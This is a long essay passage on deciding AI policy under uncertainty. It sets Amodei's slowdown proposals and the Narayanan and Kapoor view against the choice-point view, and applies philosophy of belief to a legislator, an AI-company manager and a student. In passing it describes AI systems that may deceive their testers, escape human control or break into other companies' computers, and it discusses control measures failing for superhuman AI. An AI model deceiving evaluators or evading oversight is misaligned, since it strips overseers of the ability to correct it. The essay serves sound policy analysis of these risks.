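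Some critics find Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. He first read the September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is a more accurate figure.

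Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 12 weeks. If each wait lasted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, six would add about 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of what he asked for in September. The real delay could be shorter, because engineers could use older models to keep improving the next one during each wait.

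Anthropic has already used another part of its slowdown, the delay to its next training run, to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This is evidence that a delay can make a company safer, but it doesn't show how many such problems remain or how much the company has learned about alignment.

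### Learning by using AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people learn how a technology fails mainly by using it. If so, delaying deployment also delays the lessons. Kokotajlo and his co-authors partly agree. In a joint essay in Asterisk, the two groups say the spread of AI products is generally good, in part because it teaches people about AI's strengths and risks and lets defenders practise with it, but they do not recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

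We can add this to the earlier example by replacing the wait with a trial. Suppose the developer first runs the project at one-twentieth of its full size, and only this trial can reveal whether the project is dangerous. Delaying the full project still reduces its value by 5. If the project is dangerous, the trial loses *L*/20, so the plan is worth 85 − 0.005*L*, ignoring any small gain from the trial itself. This is better than going ahead at full size whenever *L* is more than about 53. A trial is therefore almost as good as learning the truth without any loss, and much better than a wait that teaches nothing.

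The calculation assumes that a small trial can do only a small amount of damage. That is reasonable for a tool that helps a few hospitals read X-rays, since doctors can check its work and the hospitals can stop using it. But a single copy of an AI system that can spread itself over the internet might do nearly as much damage as a thousand copies. If even the smallest trial risks losing the whole of *L*, it is just as dangerous as going ahead. People would then have to learn from weaker systems, isolated tests or theory, which may teach them less.

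The two views can therefore lead to different recommendations for different systems without contradicting each other. "Deploy and learn" suits systems whose failures people can contain, but people should not deploy a system to find out whether they can contain its failures.

### The cost of overreacting

Someone who does not know which view is true can err by restricting AI severely when ordinary corrections would have been enough, or by relying on later corrections that nobody will be able to make.

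Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about the first mistake. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they set out what makes a government intervention "extraordinary":

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect but that has not happened.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
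- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention need not have all three features, but the more it has, the better its justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes right, but they want governments to check first whether something less restrictive would work.

Their main example of the burden is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think AI has no such bottleneck. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to control published models, access to models over the internet and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would also have to tighten these controls as models became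 cheaper to train. They add that new technologies lead governments to overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime.

This is a strong argument against trying to keep AI away from everyone who might misuse it. It applies much less to a law about handing over AI research, which would have only one of the three features. Such a law would be precautionary, but it would restrict the companies whose own systems might do the harm, and a legislature could pass it in the normal way.

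Bostrom lists further ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Research might move to less careful companies or countries, or into the military if governments exempt national security. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A short moratorium might also turn into a permanent ban.

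### A 10% credence can be enough

Suppose that overreacting causes a loss of 1 and underreacting a loss of 9, and that *p* is a person's credence that a real choice point is coming. If she does nothing, her expected loss is 9*p*. If she supports an intervention that is certain to work, her expected loss is 1 − *p*, because the intervention is a mistake only if there is no choice point. The two are equal when *p* is 10%. Above that, she should support the intervention, even if she still thinks the normal-technology view is almost 90% likely to be right.

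This result depends heavily on the assumption that the intervention is certain to work. If it prevents the disaster only half the time, she needs a credence above 18%, and if it works one time in ten, she needs 53%. So it matters a great deal whether restrictions would hold up against rivals, theft and cheaper training. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that controls on access would gain a few months at most, such controls may not be worth imposing even for someone who is fairly worried.

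The relative harm of underreacting and overreacting matters just as much. Someone who thinks underreacting would be a million times worse will want to intervene at a credence of about one in a million, which makes almost any restriction seem justified. But overreacting could also do permanent damage. Bostrom mentions a ban that never ends, and a powerful system of control, built to enforce a pause, that pushes society towards totalitarianism. If both mistakes were equally likely to cause a permanent loss, and the losses were equally bad, the threshold for intervening would be a credence of 50%.

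Nobody can measure these costs, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust the probabilities either. The formula still helps locate disagreements. Two people with the same 20% credence may support opposite policies because one expects a pause to work and the other expects it to move research to another country.

### Measures that suit both views

Some measures do little harm if the normal-technology view is right and help if it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Besides the defences described earlier, they want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests of schools, hospitals and small agencies, and to reward people who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry. Better security makes a hospital safer whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign government or an escaped AI system. To guard against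 biological attacks, they suggest tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that officials can find gaps in the safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience also has a weakness. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they do not think the American government is good at any of these. A president acting alone can quickly restrict a few AI companies, which makes restriction tempting even when it works less well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments that neglect resilience now to resort to harsher measures later.

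In the joint essay in Asterisk, writers from both camps support further policies. They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should assume any AI system might be misaligned. They would not let current systems control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want governments to employ people who understand AI, and to watch for an "intelligence explosion" that a company keeps secret.

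Companies have started on some of this. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Amodei notes that the White House accord of September encourages other companies to do something similar. A voluntary arrangement is weaker than the duties the joint essay calls for, because a company can withdraw if it finds the evaluators inconvenient.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, turn this approach into a general strategy. They assume that transformative AI might arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They argue that governments should prepare to regulate, rather than leave everything to the market or impose strict rules now. In their view, companies have too little reason to prevent harm to the rest of society, while strict rules could drive development abroad and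 would have to cover risks that officials do not yet understand.

Both their list and the joint essay's cover reporting and whistleblowers. Theirs also includes secure ways for allied governments to share information, voluntary standards for protecting model weights, and legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute. They want governments to start now because a competent institution takes years to build, and one begun only once the danger is obvious may be ready too late.

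The earlier figures show why this can appeal to someone who leans towards the normal-technology view. Suppose the preparations involve a loss of 0.1, a tenth of the loss from overreacting, and allow a government to prevent half of the disasters it otherwise could not. They are worthwhile at any credence above about 2%, because 0.02 × 0.5 × 9 is roughly 0.1. A person who thinks strong restrictions would be a mistake today can consistently want the government to be able to impose them.

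But Winter and Bullock go too far in arguing that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly would be worth doing. The same reasoning would justify the severe restrictions they oppose. They also say their proposals would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies, which is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for compulsory testing. Governments can also misuse the powers they have prepared. Winter and Bullock's calculation depends on officials acting only when they need to, but in June officials barred foreigners from using Fable 5 because of abilities that, according to Anthropic, weaker models already had.

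### When the choice arrives

Imagine that a company tells a government that in two weeks it will let its newest model direct its AI research. If the government has followed all this advice, its own experts can read the test results, and hospitals and power companies are better protected than before. Somebody still has to decide whether to allow the handover. If officials are still discussing it after two weeks, the company will proceed.

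Resilience gives people time to recover from a failure, but it helps least in a handover, where they may lose the means to notice a failure or respond to it. The joint essay describes a disagreement about this danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other ways of controlling AI can make up for imperfect alignment. Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree about weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

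They also have no shared answer for later systems. Their rule against letting AI run technology companies applies to current AI. Kokotajlo and his two co-authors think it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control, though someone will have to decide what counts as showing this.

Amodei's proposed law comes closer to answering the question. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they begin to train it, when they begin to use it internally, and when they release it. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. An expert agency could extend the waiting period before a model helps to build its successors. Amodei also wants to stop companies from passing certain capability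 levels unless safety has improved to match. He gives no figures for those levels and leaves the agency to set them.

A law of this kind could be the policy Bostrom recommends, in which evidence determines the date. To work, it would need to specify the evidence before a company has a finished model and a rival close behind. It would also need to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear, which is likely with a system that may be able to deceive its testers. Unclear evidence would leave human researchers in charge if the company has to show that the handover is safe, though it could apply again later, but would let the handover go ahead if the government has to show that it is dangerous.

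A national law would not bind a company in another country, so if a foreign rival were about to hand over its own research, a government that refused permission at home would delay the handover but not prevent it. Lifland would therefore pause first and then negotiate with China, while Amodei would slow down at home and pursue an agreement at the same time. Both plans would need a way to check that the other side was keeping its promise. Such checks take time to build, as do the institutions that Winter and Bullock want governments to start on now.

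## What does each view imply for someone who has not made up their mind?

Officials may have to answer a company's request before they know which view of AI is right. They can act without deciding which view to believe, but philosophers disagree about whether people in their position may also choose to believe one.

The English mathematician William Clifford gave the strictest answer in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old and rather weak ship. The owner suspects it is not seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that the ship has come through many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board. He comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

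Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths because the evidence he had gave him no right to believe that the ship was safe. Clifford says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived. He concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

Clifford blames the shipowner for believing that his ship was sound, as well as for letting it sail. He agrees that an owner who is certain of his ship must still have it inspected, but he thinks someone who already holds a strong belief, or wants to hold it, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. If he is right, outsiders should test an AI company's models even when its staff are honest.

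### When James lets belief run ahead of the evidence

James wrote *The Will to Believe* partly to answer Clifford. He argued that a person may, and in fact must, settle a question by their hopes, fears and temperament, but only when the option is living, forced and momentous and the question "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds". Someone who leaves such a question open is also following a feeling, he thought, and runs the same risk of missing the truth.

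James distinguished two aims, gaining truths and avoiding errors. A person who believes nothing avoids all errors but gains no truths. James thought Clifford cared too much about avoiding errors, and compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

James's condition that intellectual grounds cannot settle the question sets him apart from someone who recommends a belief because it is useful. *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* points out that the condition would be arbitrary if his argument were only prudential, since a belief can be useful whether or not evidence could settle the question.

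It also limits what James can offer someone who is undecided about AI. Whether anyone could undo a handover of AI research is largely a factual question, and relevant evidence keeps arriving. That evidence may not settle the question before a vote, and James did ask whether people can always wait for evidence "with impunity". But evidence might still settle it later, and his condition better fits questions that evidence could never settle, such as questions of value. No experiment can determine how many years of medical progress a legislator should give up for a slightly lower risk of losing control, and James said that people must consult the heart to compare such things.

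James's permission also requires that the option be momentous. The two sides disagree about whether any decision about AI is momentous, so someone who relied on this permission to believe the choice-point view would first have to assume much of that view.

James also thought that religious believers gain something by believing, which they would lose by staying neutral. Believing in a choice point has no such benefit in itself. A law against unsupervised self-improvement protects people equally well whether the legislators who passed it were convinced that there is a choice point or only worried that there might be one.

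Another of his arguments, that some things happen only if people expect them to, suits AI better. A few robbers can loot a train because they can count on one another, while each passenger fears that nobody will back him up. If every passenger expected the others to resist with him, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. AI companies that each expect the others to race are in a similar position. But a passenger who resists alone may be shot, so it is dangerous to trust the others without good evidence about what they will do. An agreement with inspections could give AI companies that evidence, and they would then not need to rely on faith.

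### High stakes can count for belief or against it

James holds that high stakes help make belief permissible. Many recent philosophers draw the opposite lesson and defend pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical matters, such as how bad it would be to be wrong, affect whether a person knows something. Fantl and McGrath (2007), in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, argue that knowledge is "not purely epistemic".

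In an example from Jason Stanley, a couple, Hannah and Sarah, want to deposit their pay on a Friday afternoon but see long queues at the bank. Hannah was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she says she knows it will be open tomorrow. Her claim sounds right if little depends on the deposit. If a bill is due and their account is nearly empty, she seems to need better evidence, because banks change their hours.

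Mark Schroeder explains in *stakes, withholding, and the subject-sensitivity of ‘knows’* (2008) that higher stakes favour withholding belief only if they make believing something false worse than having no belief. The paper is an early version of an article he published in 2012.

| Case | Cost of a false belief | Cost of no belief | What the model favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday at the bank, no bill due | An extra trip | A wait in the queue | Belief on modest evidence |
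| Friday at the bank, bill due | An unpaid bill | A wait in the queue | Withholding |
| Saturday, 20 minutes before closing; one of two branches is open and there is time to try only one | An unpaid bill | An unpaid bill | Belief on modest evidence |
| Engineers choosing an alloy for a space shuttle, with time for more research | Astronauts' deaths | A delay | Withholding |

In the model, believing is at least as reasonable as withholding when the weight of the evidence plus the cost of no belief is at least as great as the cost of a false belief. Suppose Hannah's evidence has a weight of 3 and a false belief would cost 10. If having no belief costs 1, the total on the side of belief is 4 and she should withhold. If having no belief also costs 10, the total is 13 and she may believe. (The model also compares each belief with its opposite, which makes no difference here.)

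James's forced options resemble the Saturday case, where having no belief seems as bad as having the wrong one. Clifford's shipowner is more like the engineers, because he could have kept the ship in port.

Anderson and Hawthorne (2019), in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes*, add that defenders of pragmatic encroachment rely on two ideas that do not fit together well: that falling short of certainty sometimes changes what a person should do, and that higher stakes make knowledge harder. Falling short of certainty can matter even when little is at stake. If you are 99% sure that the bank is open, you should still refuse a bet that wins a penny if it is and loses five pounds if it isn't. On Saturday a great deal may be at stake, but Hannah should drive to the same branch however large the bill is. Knowing that the stakes are enormous is therefore not enough to tell anyone how much evidence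 they need about AI, because both mistakes could be enormous.

In *The Epistemic Consequences of Forced Choice*, Schroeder (2017) later gave up part of this model in reply to a critic, Andy Mueller. He now thinks that no situation can make a person choose one belief or another, because "forced action does not require belief". Hannah can drive to the branch that is more likely to be open without believing that it is. Having no belief is therefore probably never a great disadvantage. In the revised model, the possible harm from error still counts against believing, but a deadline no longer counts in favour of it.

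A game show from his earlier draft illustrates the change. Hannah and Sarah must say whether the bank will be open tomorrow. They double their winnings if they answer correctly, keep them if they wrongly say "no", and lose everything if they wrongly say "yes" or don't answer. On the earlier model, it could be more rational for Hannah to *believe* the bank will be closed, even though her evidence suggests it will be open. Schroeder himself called the case controversial.

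We can avoid that odd result by asking only what she should say. If she has won 100 so far and her credence that the bank will be open is *p*, "yes" is worth 200*p* and "no" is worth 100*p* + 200(1 − *p*). "Yes" is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. With a credence of 60%, she should answer "no", and she can still think that the bank will probably be open.

### What a deadline does to an open mind

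In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Jane Friedman (2017) argues that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if she is inquiring into it. She can be inquiring without actively gathering evidence, as long as the question is on her "research agenda", meaning that she aims to answer it and is at least a little alert to information that bears on it. A detective and a refuse collector may pick up the same objects at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring into who committed the crime, because she is trying to find out.

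If Friedman is right, people who must act by a deadline may still suspend judgment afterward. A legislator who votes on an AI bill still doesn't know whether a choice point is coming, and she can keep inquiring after the vote. But if she then stops caring about the answer, she is no longer suspending judgment.

Friedman's condition may be too strict. Someone could decide that nobody will ever know whether a handover would be reversible, stop looking for an answer, and still be agnostic. But it is a useful standard for officials, who can say they are keeping an open mind when nobody is working on the question.

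Julia Staffel, in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, distinguishes transitional attitudes, which people hold while they are still working through their evidence, from the terminal attitudes they reach when they have finished. In her example, Una, a logic student, has to say whether a formula is a tautology (true in every possible case). She starts out 50% confident that it is, then writes out a truth table and becomes 80% confident. She begins a proof to check her work, but runs out of time and writes "tautology".

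Una acts on her 80% confidence because of the deadline, but she has not reached a conclusion, and she can finish the proof at home. Staffel observes that people are reluctant to base decisions on transitional credences unless something like a time limit forces them to. This reluctance is reasonable, because such credences can change sharply without new evidence. In another of her examples, a detective is 90% confident that Fred is the murderer, then drops to 2% after looking at the same evidence more carefully.

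Suspended judgment can also be terminal, as when a legislator has studied everything available and found that it doesn't settle the matter. On Staffel's account, too, she can vote while still suspending judgment. Whether her suspension is terminal affects how she should use any extra time. If she has not yet worked through METR's findings on Anthropic, another month of study could change her mind. If she has, she will probably gain more by requiring companies to disclose information she lacks.

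### Are there any probabilities to act on?

Even Clifford thought people often have a duty to "act upon probabilities" when the evidence does not justify belief, because the results of acting might give them evidence that does. This is good advice for a small trial of an AI tool, but less useful for a handover of AI research, because people might not be able to respond to what they learned.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a July 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. In the subtitle, they called these estimates speculation laundered through "pseudo-quantification".

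People can usually justify a probability by counting past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, or by calculating it from a well-tested theory. Nobody can do either for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, which is very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe this decade at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If the decade passes safely, the first will have given that result a 90% chance and the second 99%. This favors the second forecaster by a Bayes factor of only 1.1, so after a decade we would still hardly know which one to trust.

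One reply is that a legislator who refuses to use numbers is still judging how likely the danger is. If she rejects a restriction as unnecessary, she is treating the danger as too unlikely to justify the burden. The prediction that people will be able to correct mistakes they make with far more advanced AI also has no track record. Evidence too poor to support a credence of 10% is also too poor to support a credence of almost zero.

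Another reply is that she can use a range. With the illustrative costs given earlier, preparing to regulate was worthwhile above a credence of about 2%, and a restriction that works half the time was worthwhile above 18%. Someone who can say only that her credence is between 3% and 30% should therefore support the preparations, but has no clear answer about the restriction. A single figure of 10% would have hidden that uncertainty. But the ends of a range are also guesses, and a range from 0.1% to 60% would settle neither decision.

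The objection is more convincing when governments use such numbers to justify coercion. A person can stake her own career on a hunch, but a government that restricts other people owes them reasons they can examine. "Many officials think the risk is 10%" is a poor reason. A better one is that a company's agents broke into other companies' computers and the company took a week to notice. Someone who estimates the risk very differently can check that claim and argue about what follows from it.

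### A legislator with a bill in front of her

Suppose a legislator has to vote on a bill that would require a regulator's approval before a company lets AI direct its AI research.

If she accepted the choice-point view, she would want the law in force before the first handover. She would care more about prior approval than fines, since a fine cannot restore control, and she would put the burden of proof on the company. She would also talk to legislators in other countries, because companies are more likely to hold back if they expect their foreign rivals to do the same.

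If she accepted the normal-technology view, she would probably see the bill as regulating development when it should regulate deployment. She would spend most of her time on other laws. She would see little point in subsidising a race to AGI, and would look instead at rules that prohibit useful applications of AI. Narayanan thinks there are often good reasons for such rules, but that governments will have to revise them before people can adopt AI widely.

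An undecided legislator can support the bill if it covers only a handful of companies and a single step in their research. She can make a mistake easier to correct by having the law expire after three years unless parliament renews it. The choice-point side would object that the law might expire just when it is needed. She could require a yearly review instead, although a review is easier to ignore than an expiry date.

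She can tell voters that she does not know whether a choice point is coming, that the bill restricts few people, and that without it companies may go ahead before anyone knows the answer.

### A manager at an AI company

A manager must decide whether to let an AI agent change the code that trains the company's next model without human review. She is in much the same position as Clifford's shipowner. Skipping the review would save money, other people would suffer much of the harm if she were wrong, and she could order an inspection.

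At present both views would lead her to keep the review. Narayanan thinks an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without human involvement. An agent that writes training code for a leading company has the first two, so somebody has to check what it does. He also advises people not to treat agents as black boxes, and warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people give AI the tasks they have not mastered and lose what skill they had. A team that could no longer read the training code could not properly review it.

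The two views would lead managers to different decisions once agents became dependable. A manager who held the normal-technology view would remove checks gradually, starting with the least important changes, and watch the error rate. On the choice-point view, a low error rate is not enough to justify removing checks, because a deceptive system could also behave well while people were checking. A manager who held that view would want outsiders to test the agent and would keep people on the team who could do the work without it.

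If she is undecided, she can end human review sooner for some parts of the code than for others. A mistake in the code that draws charts of the results would be annoying, but her team could fix it later. She should keep human review longest wherever an agent could change how the company trains or monitors its models, because a mistake there could make later mistakes harder to find.

Competition makes it harder to keep the review, but it is not evidence that the agent is safe. Schroeder similarly distinguishes the harm of relying on a false belief, which can be a proper reason against holding it, from an offer of money for making up your mind, which is not a proper reason to believe anything. A bonus for finishing on time may affect what a manager does, but it should not make her more confident in the agent.

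### A student choosing a career

Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers in July 2026 that each of them had to decide which camp they were in, or where they stood between the two, because the practical consequences differ so much. If AI will be able to do all of today's work within a few years, he said, perhaps people should build wealth as fast as possible before their skills become worthless. If AI will amplify what people can do, as he believes, now is the best time to build skills that complement it, including judgment and taste. Someone who pursues wealth and turns out to be wrong about AI may have missed the best time in history to learn.

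He did not describe the opposite mistake. A student might train for six years as a specialist and then find that AI does the work. She would have missed the chance to earn and save wages while employers still needed her.

Narayanan's evidence that this will not happen soon comes from employment in whole occupations. There are more radiologists now than a decade ago, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would be basically extinct in five years. The number of translators has been roughly stable, although AI nearly matched their skill almost ten years ago. These cases are encouraging for people who already have such jobs but less informative for a student, because the total can hold steady while employers hire fewer beginners.

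She can compare the two mistakes without joining either camp. The table gives invented values for three paths.

| Path | If AI mostly replaces her work | If AI mostly amplifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The best-paid job she can get now | 10 | 5 |
| Long specialist training | 4 | 12 |
| A job with fair pay and a lot to learn | 8 | 10 |

If she thinks replacement is 50% likely, the best-paid job is worth 7.5 on average, the training 8 and the mixed job 9. With these values, the mixed job is best if she puts the probability of replacement anywhere between a third and about 71%. A student with different talents would use different numbers, and if no job combined pay with learning, she would have to choose between the best-paid job and the training. But Narayanan's mention of a spectrum suggests that many people will find something in between.

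Savings would help a student if AI replaced most workers while banks and property rights survived. The choice-point view also concerns outcomes in which savings would help less. They would be worthless if AI killed everyone, and perhaps not much use if a small group took permanent control. A student who accepts this view therefore has less reason to get rich than to work on the decision itself, for example in AI safety research or in a government department that will have to handle it.

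If Kaplan is right that the decision will come by 2030, a five-year doctorate that starts in autumn 2027 will end two years too late. On the normal-technology view, important decisions will keep coming for decades, and a better-trained person can contribute to more of them.

An undecided student can ask which opportunity is likely to disappear first. She can probably still start a doctorate in 2031, but by then a job helping to write the first law on AI research may no longer exist. That is a reason to take the job first, unless she would do it badly without the training or would never go back to university afterwards. Few career choices are momentous in James's sense, because people can change careers, though changing gets harder with age and debt.

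Some of Narayanan's advice suits her whichever path she takes. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working with AI, and he tries to master a task himself before using AI to speed it up. These habits will make her better at her work if AI amplifies it, and if AI threatens to escape human control, the world will need people who can still check what it does.

### Suspending judgment between the two views

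Someone undecided between the two views should first separate the claims that each one combines. She might believe that hospitals will take decades to reorganise around AI, reject the claim that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage, and be unsure whether people could undo a handover of AI research. If she just says "I don't know which side is right", she overstates her uncertainty and gives up conclusions for which she may have good evidence.

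Suspending judgment on the remaining question still takes some effort. Clifford imagined a busy man who says he has no time for the study that would make him a competent judge, and replied, "Then he should have no time to believe". The same man could honestly suspend judgment, but on Friedman's account he would at least have to stay alert to new evidence. He could do that by writing down in advance which observations would raise or lower his credence, such as an AI system that does good open-ended research or a company that takes back control after a handover. Otherwise he may interpret every new result as support for what he was already inclined to think.

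James warned that a sceptic is "actively playing his stake as much as the believer is". This is true of the sceptic's actions, even if Clifford is right about what he should believe. If they do nothing, the legislator may let companies go ahead, the manager leaves the review in place, and the student will probably continue on the course she is already taking. Each of them should work out what will happen by default and decide whether to accept it, which they can do without knowing which view is true.

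People who have not made up their minds can also change course without adopting either view. According to Staffel, Friedman holds that any degree of belief is in principle compatible with suspending judgment. The legislator might be undecided both when she votes for the bill in 2027, with a credence of 25% that a choice point is coming, and when she votes to repeal it in 2030, with a credence of 8%.
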